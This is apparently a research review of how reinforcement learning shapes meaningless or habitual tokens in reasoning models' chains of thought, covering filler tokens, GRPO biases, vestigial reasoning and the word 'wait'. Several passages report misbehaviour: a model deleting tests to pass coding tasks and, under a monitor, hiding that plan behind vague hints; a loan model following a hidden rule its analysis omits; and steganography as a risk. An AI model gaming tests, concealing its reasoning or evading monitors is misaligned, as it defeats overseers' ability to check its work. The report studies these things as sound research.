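Rewarding a model at random is an extreme test of the derivation. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, by giving each attempt a reward of 1 or 0 at random, with equal probability. This reward is independent of every token, so the basic formula predicts no change on average. Yet accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points from 49.4%. Training with rewards for correct answers added 29.1 points.

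Before training with random rewards, the model wrote Python code in 65% of its solutions, although it could not run the code and had to make up the output. After training, it did so in more than 90%. Its solutions with code were right 60.9% of the time, far more often than those without, so writing code more often raised accuracy even though the rewards did not depend on whether an answer was right. Llama and OLMo models, which had no equally useful habit to amplify, mostly gained little or got worse.

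Shao and colleagues attribute the change to clipping, a part of GRPO that the basic formula leaves out. The software often makes several updates from one batch of attempts, and clipping limits how far they can move a token's probability from its value when the model wrote the attempts. With the usual limit of 20%, a token at 50% can rise to 60% before clipping takes effect, but a token at 0.1% can rise only to 0.12%. This could favour habits that are already common. When they turned clipping off, code did not become more common in the runs they compared, and accuracy did not reliably improve. The unclipped runs improved or worsened by chance across random seeds, as expected from drift.

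Chen and colleagues dispute this explanation of the accuracy gain. When they trained the same model, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculated that the ordinary part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the part due to clipping. Accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. They also found gains from random rewards in a 32-billion-weight Qwen model and in a Llama model that had learned from a stronger reasoning model. They argue that random rewards do less damage to models that already answer most questions correctly, which makes those models more likely to improve.

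The two groups agree that clipping makes a model's choices more repetitive. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the model's entropy, a measure of how varied its output is, fell with clipping and rose without it. In their theory, drift without clipping also need not end with a single option. With two options and random rewards, entropy falls on average while the model picks the more common option less than 82.4% of the time, but rises when it picks that option more often.

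Clipping may therefore make a common habit almost universal even if training does not reward it. It does not explain how a rare word becomes common, because the model already used code in most solutions. Informative rewards can reverse the increase. When Shao and colleagues rewarded correct answers, code use first rose sharply, then gradually declined as the model got better at reasoning in ordinary language.

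GRPO has another bias, which weakens the penalty on padding in failed attempts. Its original version divides each attempt's contribution by the attempt's length, so a failed attempt of 2,000 tokens receives half the penalty per token of one with 1,000. Among successful attempts, the bias favours shorter ones. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that this bias may partly explain why reasoning models write longer answers as training continues, which other researchers have taken as a sign of better reasoning. Their corrected version, Dr. GRPO, stopped wrong answers from getting steadily longer.

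Dr. GRPO also drops the division by the group's standard deviation, which gives extra weight to questions that are very easy or very hard. With that division, when one attempt in eight succeeds, every token in the successful attempt gets an advantage of 2.65, including any accidental ones. This makes the random steps larger but doesn't create a lasting preference for the accidental tokens, because the seven failures balance the one success. According to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), removing these divisions makes the gradient estimates noisier.

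Developers sometimes add an entropy bonus to stop a model from settling on too few options, but this can also preserve meaningless output. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* reports experiments in which ordinary GRPO suppressed even the useful rare uses of words such as "wait" and "however". Adding an entropy bonus increased irrelevant words such as "cost" and "fine" rather than restoring the useful ones, and the model's performance collapsed even sooner.

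### Reasoning that outlives its use

A pattern that does nothing now may have been useful when training strengthened it. In *Vestigial reasoning in RL*, Caleb Biddulph (2025) argues that much of a trained model's chain of thought may be left over from an earlier stage. At first, writing out the relevant considerations leads to better answers, so training reinforces the text. Later, the model learns to reach the same answers in a single forward pass. The text then no longer affects the reward, so there is no training pressure to make it more common or to remove it.

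This example fits the derivation better than the lucky socks do. The text originally became common because it helped. Once it stops helping, training's average push on its frequency falls to zero, and the text can stay as common as it had become. Biddulph often describes training as reinforcing whatever correlates with reward. The derivation adds the condition that the correlation must hold among continuations of the same preceding text, since otherwise the reinforced text could accompany a good answer it did not help produce.

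Biddulph's main example is an experiment from *Do models say what they learn?* by Andy Arditi and colleagues. A model plays a loan officer, reads a description of an applicant, writes an analysis and recommends approval or rejection. Its instructions are to judge whether the applicant is likely to repay, but the reward depends on a hidden rule, such as approving Canadians and rejecting Americans. The model learns to follow the rule, but its analysis often omits the rule and discusses income and employment instead.

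At Biddulph's request, Arditi tested whether the trained model still needed its analysis by forcing it to begin with the recommendation. Arditi used either the original instructions or a version without the request for analysis.

| Condition | Recommendations that followed the hidden rule |
|---|---|
| Model writes its analysis first | 99.5% |
| Immediate recommendation, original instructions | 73.6% |
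| Immediate recommendation, instructions changed to match | 81.3% |

Biddulph concludes that the analysis is vestigial and attributes the drop in accuracy to the unfamiliar format. The rise from 73.6% to 81.3% supports this, since changing only the instructions recovered part of the loss. But if guessing would be right half the time, the model kept only about 48% to 63% of its improvement over guessing, so the analysis may still have helped it apply the rule. Biddulph notes that the model could, for example, include some indicator in its analysis when the applicant is Canadian, then use it to make the recommendation. The results show that the model could often apply the rule without the analysis, but they don't establish that the analysis had become useless.

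Other results from the loan experiment show which reasoning training strengthens. Arditi and colleagues tried one rule that approved applicants with positive net income and another that approved those with negative net income. When the untrained model mentioned income, it tended to favour people who had more of it. Across the attributes they tested, training tended to increase mentions of an attribute if using it had been associated with right answers before training, and to reduce them if it had been associated with wrong ones. Under the second rule, favouring higher income led to wrong answers, so a model did better if it ignored income or was distracted by something else, such as a master's degree. Training then strengthened the distraction because it helped the model avoid that mistake.

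Biddulph applies the same idea to an OpenAI experiment in which a model could cheat on programming tasks by deleting the tests. When OpenAI rewarded only the outcome, the model planned the deletion openly and briefly. When a monitor penalised it for mentioning such plans, it wrote a long attempt to solve the problem and ended with a vague hint that it would change the tests. Biddulph suggests that the attempt was originally sincere, rather than a coded message, and that the model cheated only after giving up. In this explanation, the monitor punished explicit plans to cheat, so the model never learned to skip straight to cheating and the attempt remained. Biddulph offers this as speculation and suggests checking it by tracking how the reasoning changed during training.

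### Pressures that remove useless text

In the comments on Biddulph's post, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected that pressure to be brief should eliminate most vestigial reasoning. Greenblatt was referring to cases where developers penalise length heavily, otherwise reward only outcomes, and test the model on questions like those it trained on. Biddulph's examples did not meet all these conditions, and some models with very long reasoning, such as DeepSeek's R1, were trained without a length penalty.

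The GRPO formula supports Greenblatt's view. Suppose all eight attempts at a question are right, but four contain useless filler, and a length penalty lowers the reward for those four from 1 to 0.99. The mean is 0.995 and the standard deviation is 0.005, so the attempts with filler have an advantage of −1 and the others +1. This gap is as large as the one between right and wrong answers in the earlier example. Without the penalty, the question would have caused no update. If half the attempts had been wrong, the same penalty would have changed an advantage by only about 0.02. A small length penalty is therefore most effective on questions the model has mastered, where useless text would otherwise be least likely to be removed. Versions of GRPO that do not divide by the standard deviation do not amplify the penalty this way.

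Biddulph agreed that a length penalty would probably fix vestigial reasoning. If the loan model wrote only what it needed, it would eventually write no analysis at all. But Biddulph advised against the penalty because it would also reward steganography, which is hiding information in ordinary-looking text. The model could use this to fit more reasoning into fewer tokens. Biddulph suggested that paraphrasing each sentence during training might prevent this, but someone would have to test how serious the problem is. Biddulph also saw some value in the leftover text, since it can show what the model used to consider.

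A limit on the length of attempts can have a similar effect even without an explicit penalty. The OpenAI model that deleted tests also left out small words such as "the" and "is". Biddulph attributes this to some attempts running out of space or time before earning a reward, so that training favoured using fewer words in general.

A KL penalty opposes drift more directly. It subtracts an amount from the reward that grows as the model moves away from a reference model, usually a copy from before reinforcement learning:

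objective = average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The model that maximises this objective gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref · exp(R/β). Two responses with the same reward therefore keep the relative frequency they had in the reference model, so if the frequency of a useless habit drifts, it tends to return to its reference level. The divergence here runs in the opposite direction from the one in Sullivan and Koller's theorems. It becomes large when the model often writes something the reference would almost never write, so the penalty discourages new strange words. It also helps to preserve any strange word the reference already uses.

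Many developers leave this penalty out of RLVR. Liu and colleagues explain that the penalty mattered when the reward came from a model trained on human preferences, because that model could be unreliable on unfamiliar text. A program that checks answers does not have this problem. Dropping the penalty also saves memory and computation, and may improve results.

Words can lose their meaning even when the text still reads naturally. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019) studied agents that translated through an intermediate language and received a reward only for the final result. With no other constraint, their intermediate text became repetitive. Adding a reward for text to which a language model assigned high probability reduced the drift, but the words still matched the original meaning less closely, and the agents overused common grammatical words. Similarly, a legibility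 reward can remove "marinade" but still let an ordinary word such as "scoreboard" change its meaning.

Of these pressures, length penalties are the most relevant to the phase hypothesis, because they remove useless words but can leave words that have become useful. If a model still wrote odd words on familiar questions after long training under a strong length penalty, those words would be more likely to be useful. But they could also persist because they share weights with something useful, so their persistence alone would not prove that they are useful themselves.

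## How meaningless tokens can add useful computation

A word that seems useless can still help a model, because writing it gives the network one more position at which to compute. Jozdien, who was then finishing a paper on illegible reasoning, suggested in a comment on 1a3orn's post that odd words might help by triggering extra forward passes, even if their meaning contributes nothing. Removing them would then hurt the model slightly. This would be the simplest way for an artefact to become useful, since the word itself would not have to change. Researchers study the effect with filler tokens, such as rows of dots, which carry no information about the problem.

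### More width but no more depth

At every position in a text, each layer of the network computes a vector, which is a list of numbers. Let h_l(t) be the vector at layer l and position t. Attention allows it to depend on the layer below, at the same position and all earlier ones:

h_l(t) = f_l( h_{l−1}(1), …, h_{l−1}(t) )

If a network has 60 layers, 100 dots between the question and the answer add 6,000 of these vectors, and the answer can draw on all of them. The dots let the network do more work in parallel, but because each step in the formula goes up exactly one layer, the longest chain of computations in which each needs the previous result is still 60 steps.

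Written reasoning adds depth because each token the model writes carries some information from the top layer back to the bottom. A result that took 60 steps to compute can then be the starting point for 60 more. A dot fixed in advance carries no result back, so it adds no depth. This limit is strict only for filler fixed in advance, because a model that picks its own filler could pass some information back through its choice of words.

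Theorists express this limit with TC⁰, the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve using a reasonable number of gates, including gates that check whether enough of their inputs are on. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, explain that a transformer (the standard design for language models) stays within TC⁰ even with filler, as long as the amount of filler grows no faster than some power of the input's length. It should therefore still be unable to solve every case of some problems, such as whether a path connects two points in a network. London and Kanade (2025), in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, prove that filler enlarges the set of problems that a transformer of fixed depth can solve. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, compare filler, which widens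 the circuit, with looping, which deepens it by running the same layers repeatedly. Under standard conjectures, written reasoning is more powerful than either.

These theorems describe what some setting of the weights could do. They don't say whether training would find it.

### Small models had to be taught

When Pfau and colleagues began, there was little sign that language models could use filler. Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better on common benchmarks with filler than when they answered immediately. The researchers therefore designed a task that should benefit from extra positions. The model sees a list of short digit strings and must decide whether any three of them add up to zero, adding each column separately and keeping only the last digit of each sum. For example, 15, 72 and 23 add up to zero because each column sums to 10.

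A list of 12 strings contains 220 possible triples, but a model can divide the work of checking them across a row of dots. At each dot, it adds one pair of strings in one layer and looks for a matching third string in the next layer. To answer, it then only has to check whether it found a match at any dot.

A small model with 34 million weights learned to do the task perfectly on lists of 12 when it had filler. Without filler, it reached 66% accuracy, close to guessing, despite five times as many passes over the training data. But in half of the training examples for the model with filler, the sums of the pairs replaced the dots, so it could learn which calculations to spread across the positions.

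When Pfau and colleagues trained the model on dots alone, accuracy on lists of 14 stayed at about 71%, no better than with no filler. Examples of ordinary step-by-step reasoning, where later steps depend on earlier ones, did not teach it to use the dots either. These results count against the idea that useless tokens readily acquire a function, because the dots were in every example and the network was capable of using them, but correct answers were not enough to teach it how.

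### Filler in large models

More recent models can benefit from filler without any special training. Ryan Greenblatt found that 300 counting tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18% to 34% on questions that required linking three facts. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) found similar gains in two open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. On small systems of equations, filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%.

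*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) makes the broadest comparison, covering 13 models and 17 types of filler, including numbers, animal names, the NATO alphabet and dots. The models had to multiply four-digit numbers, work out nested arithmetic expressions and count the variables in a piece of code, all without written reasoning. The paper reports gains of up to 13 percentage points. The table shows some of the results for filler that counts from 1 to 100, with ten solved examples in the prompt.

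| Model | Arithmetic, no filler | Arithmetic, filler | Multiplication, no filler | Multiplication, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% | 57.0% | 71.8% | 81.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% | 61.7% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% | 32.7% | 70.6% | 77.9% |
| GLM-5 | 11.9% | 13.4% | 42.2% | 39.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% | 9.7% | 69.6% | 69.2% |

Claude Opus 4.6's apparent 30-point gain on arithmetic is unreliable. Against instructions, the model wrote out its reasoning in about 90% of its responses. The researchers discarded those responses, which may have left mostly easy problems.

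The effect of filler on Qwen3-235B depended on the type of filler and the rest of the prompt, not only on the number of extra positions. On multiplication, the types of filler that did the most harm without solved examples gave the largest gains when the prompt included five or ten. Qwen3.5-397B's score fell from 90.6% to nearly zero when the filler consisted of animal names, because the model stopped using the short answer format and produced very long outputs. Filler can therefore change the kind of output a model produces, as well as how much it computes before answering.

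All these gains are measured against answering immediately, and Baherwani and colleagues note that they are small compared with the gains from written reasoning on the same problems. A model like o3 already writes thousands of tokens before it answers, so it is unclear how much a few dozen filler tokens would add. Filler does appear in real reasoning, though. A commenter on 1a3orn's post pointed out that GPT-5's chains of thought contained many blocks of dots, nearly all 16 dots long.

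### What happens at the filler positions

To find out where the benefit arises, Baherwani and colleagues compared animal names, which helped Qwen3-235B a lot at counting variables, with Fibonacci numbers, which helped only a little. Using a method called activation patching, they ran the model on Fibonacci filler and, one layer at a time, replaced its internal activity at the filler positions with the activity that animal names had produced there.

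Patching at layers 0 to 30 of the model's 94 recovered more than 90% of the difference in accuracy. The share fell to 79% at layer 40 and 40% at layer 60, and was slightly negative from layer 70. Baherwani and colleagues conclude that the benefit arises in the early layers. But patching the first layers is almost the same as swapping the words, so it was bound to recover most of the difference. The later decline is more informative, because it suggests that the filler's contribution has already reached the answer by about layer 70.

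Simple classifiers called linear probes could also often predict the correct answer from the average activity across the filler. At layer 75, they were right 70% of the time for animal names and 55% for Fibonacci numbers, compared with 20% for guessing. The filler positions therefore held information about the answer, although the model did not necessarily use it.

A masking experiment on multiplication, however, suggests that filler can improve accuracy without adding useful computation. With no solved examples in the prompt, Qwen3-235B got 57.3% right without filler and 60.9% with counting filler. When the researchers blocked the filler positions from attending to anything before them, including the question, accuracy was still 60.7%. The model could not have used those positions to work on the question, because no information about it reached them. The filler may have helped by changing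 how the model distributed its attention, or simply by moving the answer further from the question.

Experiments by Brauer and colleagues show that other models use filler positions to process the question. In one task, DeepSeek V3 had to recall a fact and add a number to it, as in "the age at which Mozart died plus 93". Filler raised its accuracy from 54% to about 72%. The researchers then took pairs of questions with the same number but different facts and copied the stored activity at 100 filler dots from one question to the other. The first question's answer rose from 96th to 11th place in the model's ranking of possible outputs for the second question, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases.

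When the task was to add two facts, the first fact was readable at early dots and the second at later ones, and their sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. The researchers then changed only the first fact and copied only the 12 positions where it was readable, which produced 93% of the effect of copying the whole filler. Copying the other 41 positions had little effect.

The results also fit the theory that filler adds width but not depth. When the model solved systems of equations with filler, intermediate values appeared across the dots in the same order through the layers as when it answered immediately. In written reasoning, however, each value appeared just before the model wrote it down. The equations need only a few sequential steps, and DeepSeek V3 has about 60 layers, so filler can help with them without allowing a longer chain of steps than the network's depth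 permits.

The masking result comes from a different model and task, so it does not contradict these findings. But it means that a gain from filler is not by itself evidence of hidden reasoning about the question, because a nonsense word could improve an answer just by changing the conditions under which the rest of the network operates.

### Reinforcement learning did not make filler useful

In all these experiments, researchers chose the filler and tested models that had already been trained. The phase hypothesis depends more on whether training gives filler a function. Baherwani and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3-235B with reinforcement learning on multiplication and arithmetic. The model wrote its own filler, then an answer, and received a reward only if the answer was correct.

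The model soon began to use some kinds of filler much more than others. On multiplication, it settled on the NATO alphabet, colours and fruits after about 30 training steps. On arithmetic, its choice of filler was still changing late in training. It also produced new kinds of filler, such as lists of cities and shapes. From word counts alone, one could have concluded that the model had learned which tokens helped it think.

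The accuracy figures do not support this. After training on multiplication, the model scored 73.19% without filler and 73.62% with random numbers inserted before the answer, a difference that chance could easily produce on 10,000 problems. When it wrote the random numbers itself, it scored 73.30%. Before this training, random numbers had added 0.8 to 3.6 points in runs with ten solved examples. Training made the model better at multiplication but gave it no lasting advantage from filler.

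The preferences also did not match how useful the filler was. In a test after 114 steps of training with freely chosen filler, the NATO alphabet lowered accuracy by 1.7 points, although it had raised accuracy by 2.9 points in the original model.

This is the most direct evidence against co-option so far, but the training method limits what it shows. Unlike ordinary GRPO, it gave the filler tokens an advantage of zero and applied the real advantage only to the answer tokens. The update therefore had no term that made a filler more likely because it had preceded a correct answer. The preferences must have come from changes to shared weights, which makes them a good example of a spandrel.

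The update could still change how the network used filler, because the gradient from the answer tokens flows back through the activations at the filler positions. The model therefore had a chance to learn to compute there, but it did not learn to do so in a way that lasted. The experiment did not test whether ordinary training, which rewards filler directly, would select useful filler over useless filler. It also tested whether the finished model depended on filler, but not whether filler helped it.

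Imitating a model that benefits from filler did not teach Qwen3-235B to benefit from it either. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen on filler and answers from Claude Opus 4.5. Qwen learned to reproduce the filler sequences and became more accurate, but it was just as accurate without them. The useful computation had happened inside Claude's network and was not contained in the text that Qwen copied.

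### Giving new tokens a function on purpose

Meaningless tokens can acquire a function if training is designed to give them one. In *Thinking Without Words*, Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026) added 64 new tokens to the vocabularies of several models. The tokens had names such as "A" and "BC" and started with random vectors, so they initially meant nothing to the models. With the paper's method, Abstract Chain-of-Thought, a model learns to write up to 128 of these tokens in place of ordinary reasoning.

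Training begins with a warm-up that alternates between two exercises. The first trains the model on a question, a written solution, a sequence of new tokens and the answer. The new tokens can attend to the written solution but the answer cannot, so anything in the solution that helps to predict the answer has to pass through the new tokens. In the second exercise, the written solution is absent, and the model learns to produce the new tokens from the question alone. After three rounds, GRPO rewards sequences that lead to good responses, as judged by another language model.

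The results for Qwen3-8B on the MATH-500 problems show how much depended on the warm-up.

| Method | Accuracy | Average tokens, including the response |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 82.4% | 1,205 |
| Fine-tuning with identical pause tokens | 78.6% | 142 |
| Fine-tuning on answers without reasoning | 85.8% | 394 |
| New tokens, reinforcement learning only | 82.0% | 118 |
| New tokens, warm-up only | 88.0% | 173 |
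| New tokens, warm-up and reinforcement learning | 90.8% | 144 |
| Written reasoning, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 92.6% | 1,671 |

With the full method, the new tokens nearly matched written reasoning at less than a tenth of the length. With reinforcement learning alone, the model did slightly worse than the original. The advantage applied to the meaningless tokens as well as the answer, unlike in the Qwen3-235B experiment, but reward alone still did not make the tokens useful. Ramji and colleagues think it might do so with much longer training.

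In the first round of the warm-up, the researchers chose the tokens at random with equal probability. By the end of the warm-up, the model used some more than others, and reinforcement learning then made the token "F" far more common than the rest. The final frequencies roughly followed a power law, with a few tokens very common and most rare, as with words in human languages. Ramji and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had learned a reusable reasoning language.

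Frequency alone is weak evidence for that, because a model can come to use certain tokens often without benefiting from them. Reinforcement learning without the warm-up also made one token, "T", the most common and several others nearly as common, but the tokens did not improve accuracy. Their frequencies were, however, less like a power law.

A permutation test gives better evidence. Shuffling the new tokens before the model answered lowered accuracy from 90.6% to 82.8%, about the level of the original model. Before reinforcement learning, shuffling had lowered it from 87.4% to 83.2%. Reinforcement learning improved accuracy only when the tokens were in their original order, which suggests that it taught the model to use the order. Shuffling plain filler would not have this effect, because the order of filler carries no information about the problem. Some of the drop may reflect how unfamiliar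 a shuffled sequence is. Shuffling the steps of written reasoning caused a larger drop, from 92.6% to 81.6%.

### Reasoning about the wrong problem

Tokens can also help when they look like reasoning but have nothing to do with the question. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained models with about 380 million weights to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. Some models learned only from solutions. Others learned to write a trace before the solution, recording each step that A*, a standard search algorithm, takes to find the path. A third group learned from swapped traces, so each maze came with its correct path but another maze's trace.

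On mazes like those in training, the models trained on solutions alone solved 10.0%, those trained with correct traces solved 79.9%, and those trained with swapped traces solved 83.3%. The gap between correct and swapped traces was much larger when the researchers trained models on a different type of maze and tested them on cave-like ones. There, the models trained with correct traces solved 62.1% and those trained with swapped traces solved 95.4%. Training with GRPO then raised the first swapped-trace model from 83.3% to 99.5%, although none of its traces was a valid search of the maze it was solving.

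The extra positions could explain the gain over training on solutions alone, since a swapped trace is long and the model could have worked on the real maze while writing about another. But the traces may also have helped during training, for example by teaching the model how neighbouring squares relate. Training another model with equally long strings of dots in place of the traces would help distinguish these explanations.

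In a smaller experiment, Valmeekam and colleagues varied the proportion of swapped traces. As the proportion rose, accuracy fell and then recovered. With all the traces swapped, accuracy matched or exceeded the result for correct traces. Models apparently adapt more easily to text that is always irrelevant than to text that is sometimes relevant. This makes generalising from the maze models to o3 risky, because o3's reasoning mixes readable argument with babble. The maze models also learned their irrelevant text from examples, whereas o3's odd words became more common during reinforcement learning.

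### Context refresh

1a3orn's context-refresh hypothesis is another explanation of how nonsense could help. A model's recent text strongly affects what it writes next, and 1a3orn doubts that any single token can make the model ignore a failed approach. A long stretch of babble might do so and make the next attempt more varied. If this sometimes led to a correct answer, training would reinforce the babble.

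The only direct evidence for this hypothesis is the o3 transcript with "Let's step back", and that sentence might have helped the model without the meaningless tokens. o3's extreme repetitions also fit the hypothesis poorly because they largely appeared after capabilities training.

Some of the filler experiments offer indirect support. Brauer and colleagues found that dots drew attention away from earlier text. In one layer of DeepSeek V3, the share of the answer position's attention going to the question fell from 15.8% to 3–4%, while 100 dots received 18%. But the dots passed on information from the question, so the model was not starting afresh. The animal names made Qwen3.5-397B abandon its answer format, which shows that filler can break an established pattern, though the effect was disastrous.

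1a3orn also predicts that removing the babble would at least lower pass@k, the chance that one or more of k attempts succeeds, because the attempts would vary less. In the reinforcement learning experiment on multiplication, filler raised pass@8 by 1.07 points, while training barely improved single-attempt accuracy. Baherwani and colleagues speculate that filler makes answers more diverse. But their model answered immediately, so it had no failed line of thought to escape from.

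To test context refresh, researchers could stop a reasoning model when it gets stuck and let it continue from four versions of the text: one with its own babble, one with the same number of dots, one with only "Let's step back" and one with nothing added. If the model found new approaches and correct answers more often with babble or dots than with nothing added, that would be the first experimental support for context refresh.

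## How a repeated word comes to carry information

Filler can help a model by adding positions at which the network computes. A repeated word could also help because of which word it is. Suppose a model has accidentally picked up a habit of writing "hmm" slightly more often after a mistake than after a correct step. The word then carries a little information about the mistake, and the model can attend to it when generating later tokens. If going back to check after "hmm" leads to more right answers than carrying on, training makes the model more likely to check.

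Writing a signal after a mistake gives the network extra depth of computation, as all written reasoning does. Later tokens can also attend to the network's internal activity at the moment of the mistake, but if the network detects the mistake in its upper layers, that information can reach the lower layers of later passes only through the token the model writes.

### How signals without a meaning acquire one

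Signalling games, which the philosopher David Lewis introduced in 1969, are a simple model of this process. A sender sees which of several states the world is in and chooses a signal, which at first has no meaning. A receiver sees only the signal and chooses an act. Both earn a reward if the act fits the state.

Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2011), in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game*, analysed players who only repeat what has worked before. Let V(i, j) be 1 plus the number of past successes in which the sender used signal j for state i. The players then choose at random with these probabilities:

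P(signal j | state i) = V(i, j) / Σ_l V(i, l)

P(act i | signal j) = V(i, j) / Σ_k V(k, j)

With two states and two signals, every V starts at 1, so the players at first succeed half the time by luck. Suppose their first success comes when the sender uses signal A for state 1. The sender now has a two-thirds chance of choosing A in state 1, and the receiver has the same chance of responding to A with act 1. Their overall chance of success rises from 50% to 37/72, or about 51.4%. Further successes with the same pairing become more likely, so the pairing grows stronger.

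Earlier work had proved that in this smallest game the players eventually reach a perfect code, with one signal for each state. Hu and colleagues proved that in larger games the chance of success still rises on average. However, the players may settle on a flawed code, in which one signal stands for several states or several signals stand for one state. One flawed code in the paper reaches only 80% of the best possible success rate. A vocabulary that arose in a language model this way could therefore be useful even if its meanings were vague and overlapping.

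The receiver in this game has no other source of information, but a later position in a language model can attend to all the preceding text. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, studied a game in which the receiver had other information. Two artificial agents both saw a table of payoffs, exchanged messages and then acted. The messages came to predict the sender's next action, as if the agents were announcing their plans. But in 89% of the simplest games, changing the message had almost no effect on what the other agent did.

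The researchers then trained agents while replacing their messages with random ones before delivery, so the originals could not influence anyone. The association between an agent's message and its own action was almost as strong, at 0.198 compared with 0.202 in the normal game. It fell to 0.028 when each agent used separate networks for messages and actions. In the shared network, training had separated situations by the best action, and the messages reflected this separation as a by-product, which makes them spandrels in this report's terms.

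Lowe and colleagues use "positive signaling" to mean that a message is associated with the sender's situation or actions, and "positive listening" to mean that it affects the receiver. The survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) points out that a receiver can ignore even a very informative message. A word in a chain of thought could likewise carry information that the rest of the computation never uses.

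### The states that come before "wait"

Researchers have studied "wait" more closely than any other habitual word in reasoning models. In *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025) looked for internal activity that makes the word more or less likely. They used an 8-billion-parameter model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek's R1. They decomposed its activity at one layer into 32,768 recurring patterns, called features, and estimated how much each feature changed the probability of "wait" when the feature was active just before the word. They took the 50 features that raised the probability most and the 50 that lowered it most, and strengthened or weakened them one at a time while the model wrote.

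On a sample problem, some of these changes made the model start again, express uncertainty or recall irrelevant facts. On 100 mathematics problems, strengthening any of three features left accuracy within three percentage points of the original 81%, while strengthening a fourth reduced it to 61%. The internal state before "wait" therefore influences both the word and the reasoning that follows. But the researchers changed the state itself, so the reasoning could have changed even if the word had no effect.

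These states may also contain information about the answer. *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) estimated how closely a model's internal state at each token was related to the correct answer. The estimate rose sharply in no more than 5% of steps, and the states at these peaks often favoured tokens such as "So", "Hmm" and "Wait". The peaks were weaker in models without training in reasoning. Preventing a reasoning model from writing such words lowered its accuracy, while suppressing the same number of random tokens had little effect. However, another study, NoWait, found that banning similar words barely reduced accuracy in models trained with reinforcement learning.

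"Wait" also has more than one use. *Oops, Wait* (2026) compares where the word appears with the point where the model's probability for its answer suddenly jumps. Before the jump, "wait" usually extends or reconsiders the reasoning. After the jump, it usually introduces a second check or a restatement. The information the word carries therefore depends on the surrounding text.

### Where "wait" comes from

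DeepSeek reported that "wait" became much more common during R1-Zero's training, and many people took this as a sign that reinforcement learning had taught the model to reconsider. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) traced the word through the training of many open models and found that the models had nearly always picked it up from training text before reinforcement learning began.

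They first examined zero-RL, which is reinforcement learning applied directly to a base model without fine-tuning on examples of reasoning. Eighteen such runs started from base models that hardly ever wrote "wait". Accuracy on the MATH-500 problems rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but in 17 of the runs the word still appeared fewer than 0.05 times per 1,000 tokens. Open-Reasoner-Zero, a 32-billion-weight model, went from 10.8% to 91.4% and wrote "wait" only four times in almost 2.4 million tokens. Its low starting score was partly due to the prompt format, but its final score shows that a model can solve these problems without the word.

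The exception was a model trained from Qwen3-4B, which reached 0.29 occurrences per 1,000 tokens. Kou and colleagues suggest that the word was already latent in this base model, whose pretraining text contained extra reasoning and synthetic material. When they trained the same base model with their own recipe, the final rate was only 0.03 occurrences per 1,000 tokens.

By contrast, 13 of 14 models adopted "wait" after fine-tuning on written reasoning. The researchers could date the word's adoption most precisely in OLMo-3, whose developers released checkpoints from every stage of training. The word appeared about 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens after the main part of pretraining and 4.03 times after mid-training, a later stage whose text included worked reasoning. Human raters judged that 15 of 27 sampled uses after mid-training expressed second thoughts, compared with 2 of 27 before. The comparison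 does not show which training examples taught the model the word.

The word "wait" already introduced second thoughts in human writing and in the reasoning that models learned from. Because it did not begin as a useless by-product, it provides only limited evidence about the phase hypothesis. Studying it can still show how reinforcement learning changes the information that an existing word carries.

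### More frequent and more worn

Reinforcement learning does not always make "wait" more frequent, even when the base model already uses the word. OLMo-3's developers released checkpoints from RL-Zero, a reinforcement learning run that started from the base model. In that run, "wait" rose from 4.9 occurrences per 1,000 tokens to 17.0 at step 1,900, then fell to 12.4 in the final checkpoint. A similar run of MiMo, a model from Xiaomi, raised it from 4.95 to 6.62. But when Kou and colleagues trained the OLMo-3 base model with their own version of GRPO, without a KL penalty, the word was at 0.81 times its original frequency after 400 steps, compared with 1.58 times at the same point in the developers' run.

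The way the model wrote the word also changed during RL-Zero.

| Measure | Base model | Final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Share of uses that open a sentence | 89.6% | 89.4% |
| Share of uses written as "Wait," with a comma | 88.9% | 37.5% |
| Uses that continue a chain such as "Wait, wait", per 1,000 uses | 117.6 | 213.0 |
| Average length of sentences beginning with the word | 11.8 words | 6.1 words |

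Three checkpoints solved the same problem in roughly the same number of tokens, but "wait" appeared 10 times in the base model's solution, 16 times midway through training and 36 times at the end. The base model used it to question a result, as in "Wait, is that correct?" The final model also used it to restate values that were already right, as in "Wait, 2 is 2/1."

Kou and colleagues compare these changes to grammaticalisation, the process by which a word or phrase becomes a grammatical marker. "Going to" originally described movement, but it now also marks the future, where it is often shortened to "gonna". Linguists have proposed that frequent use drives the process. As people repeat a phrase, its form shortens and it loses its original meaning, a loss known as bleaching.

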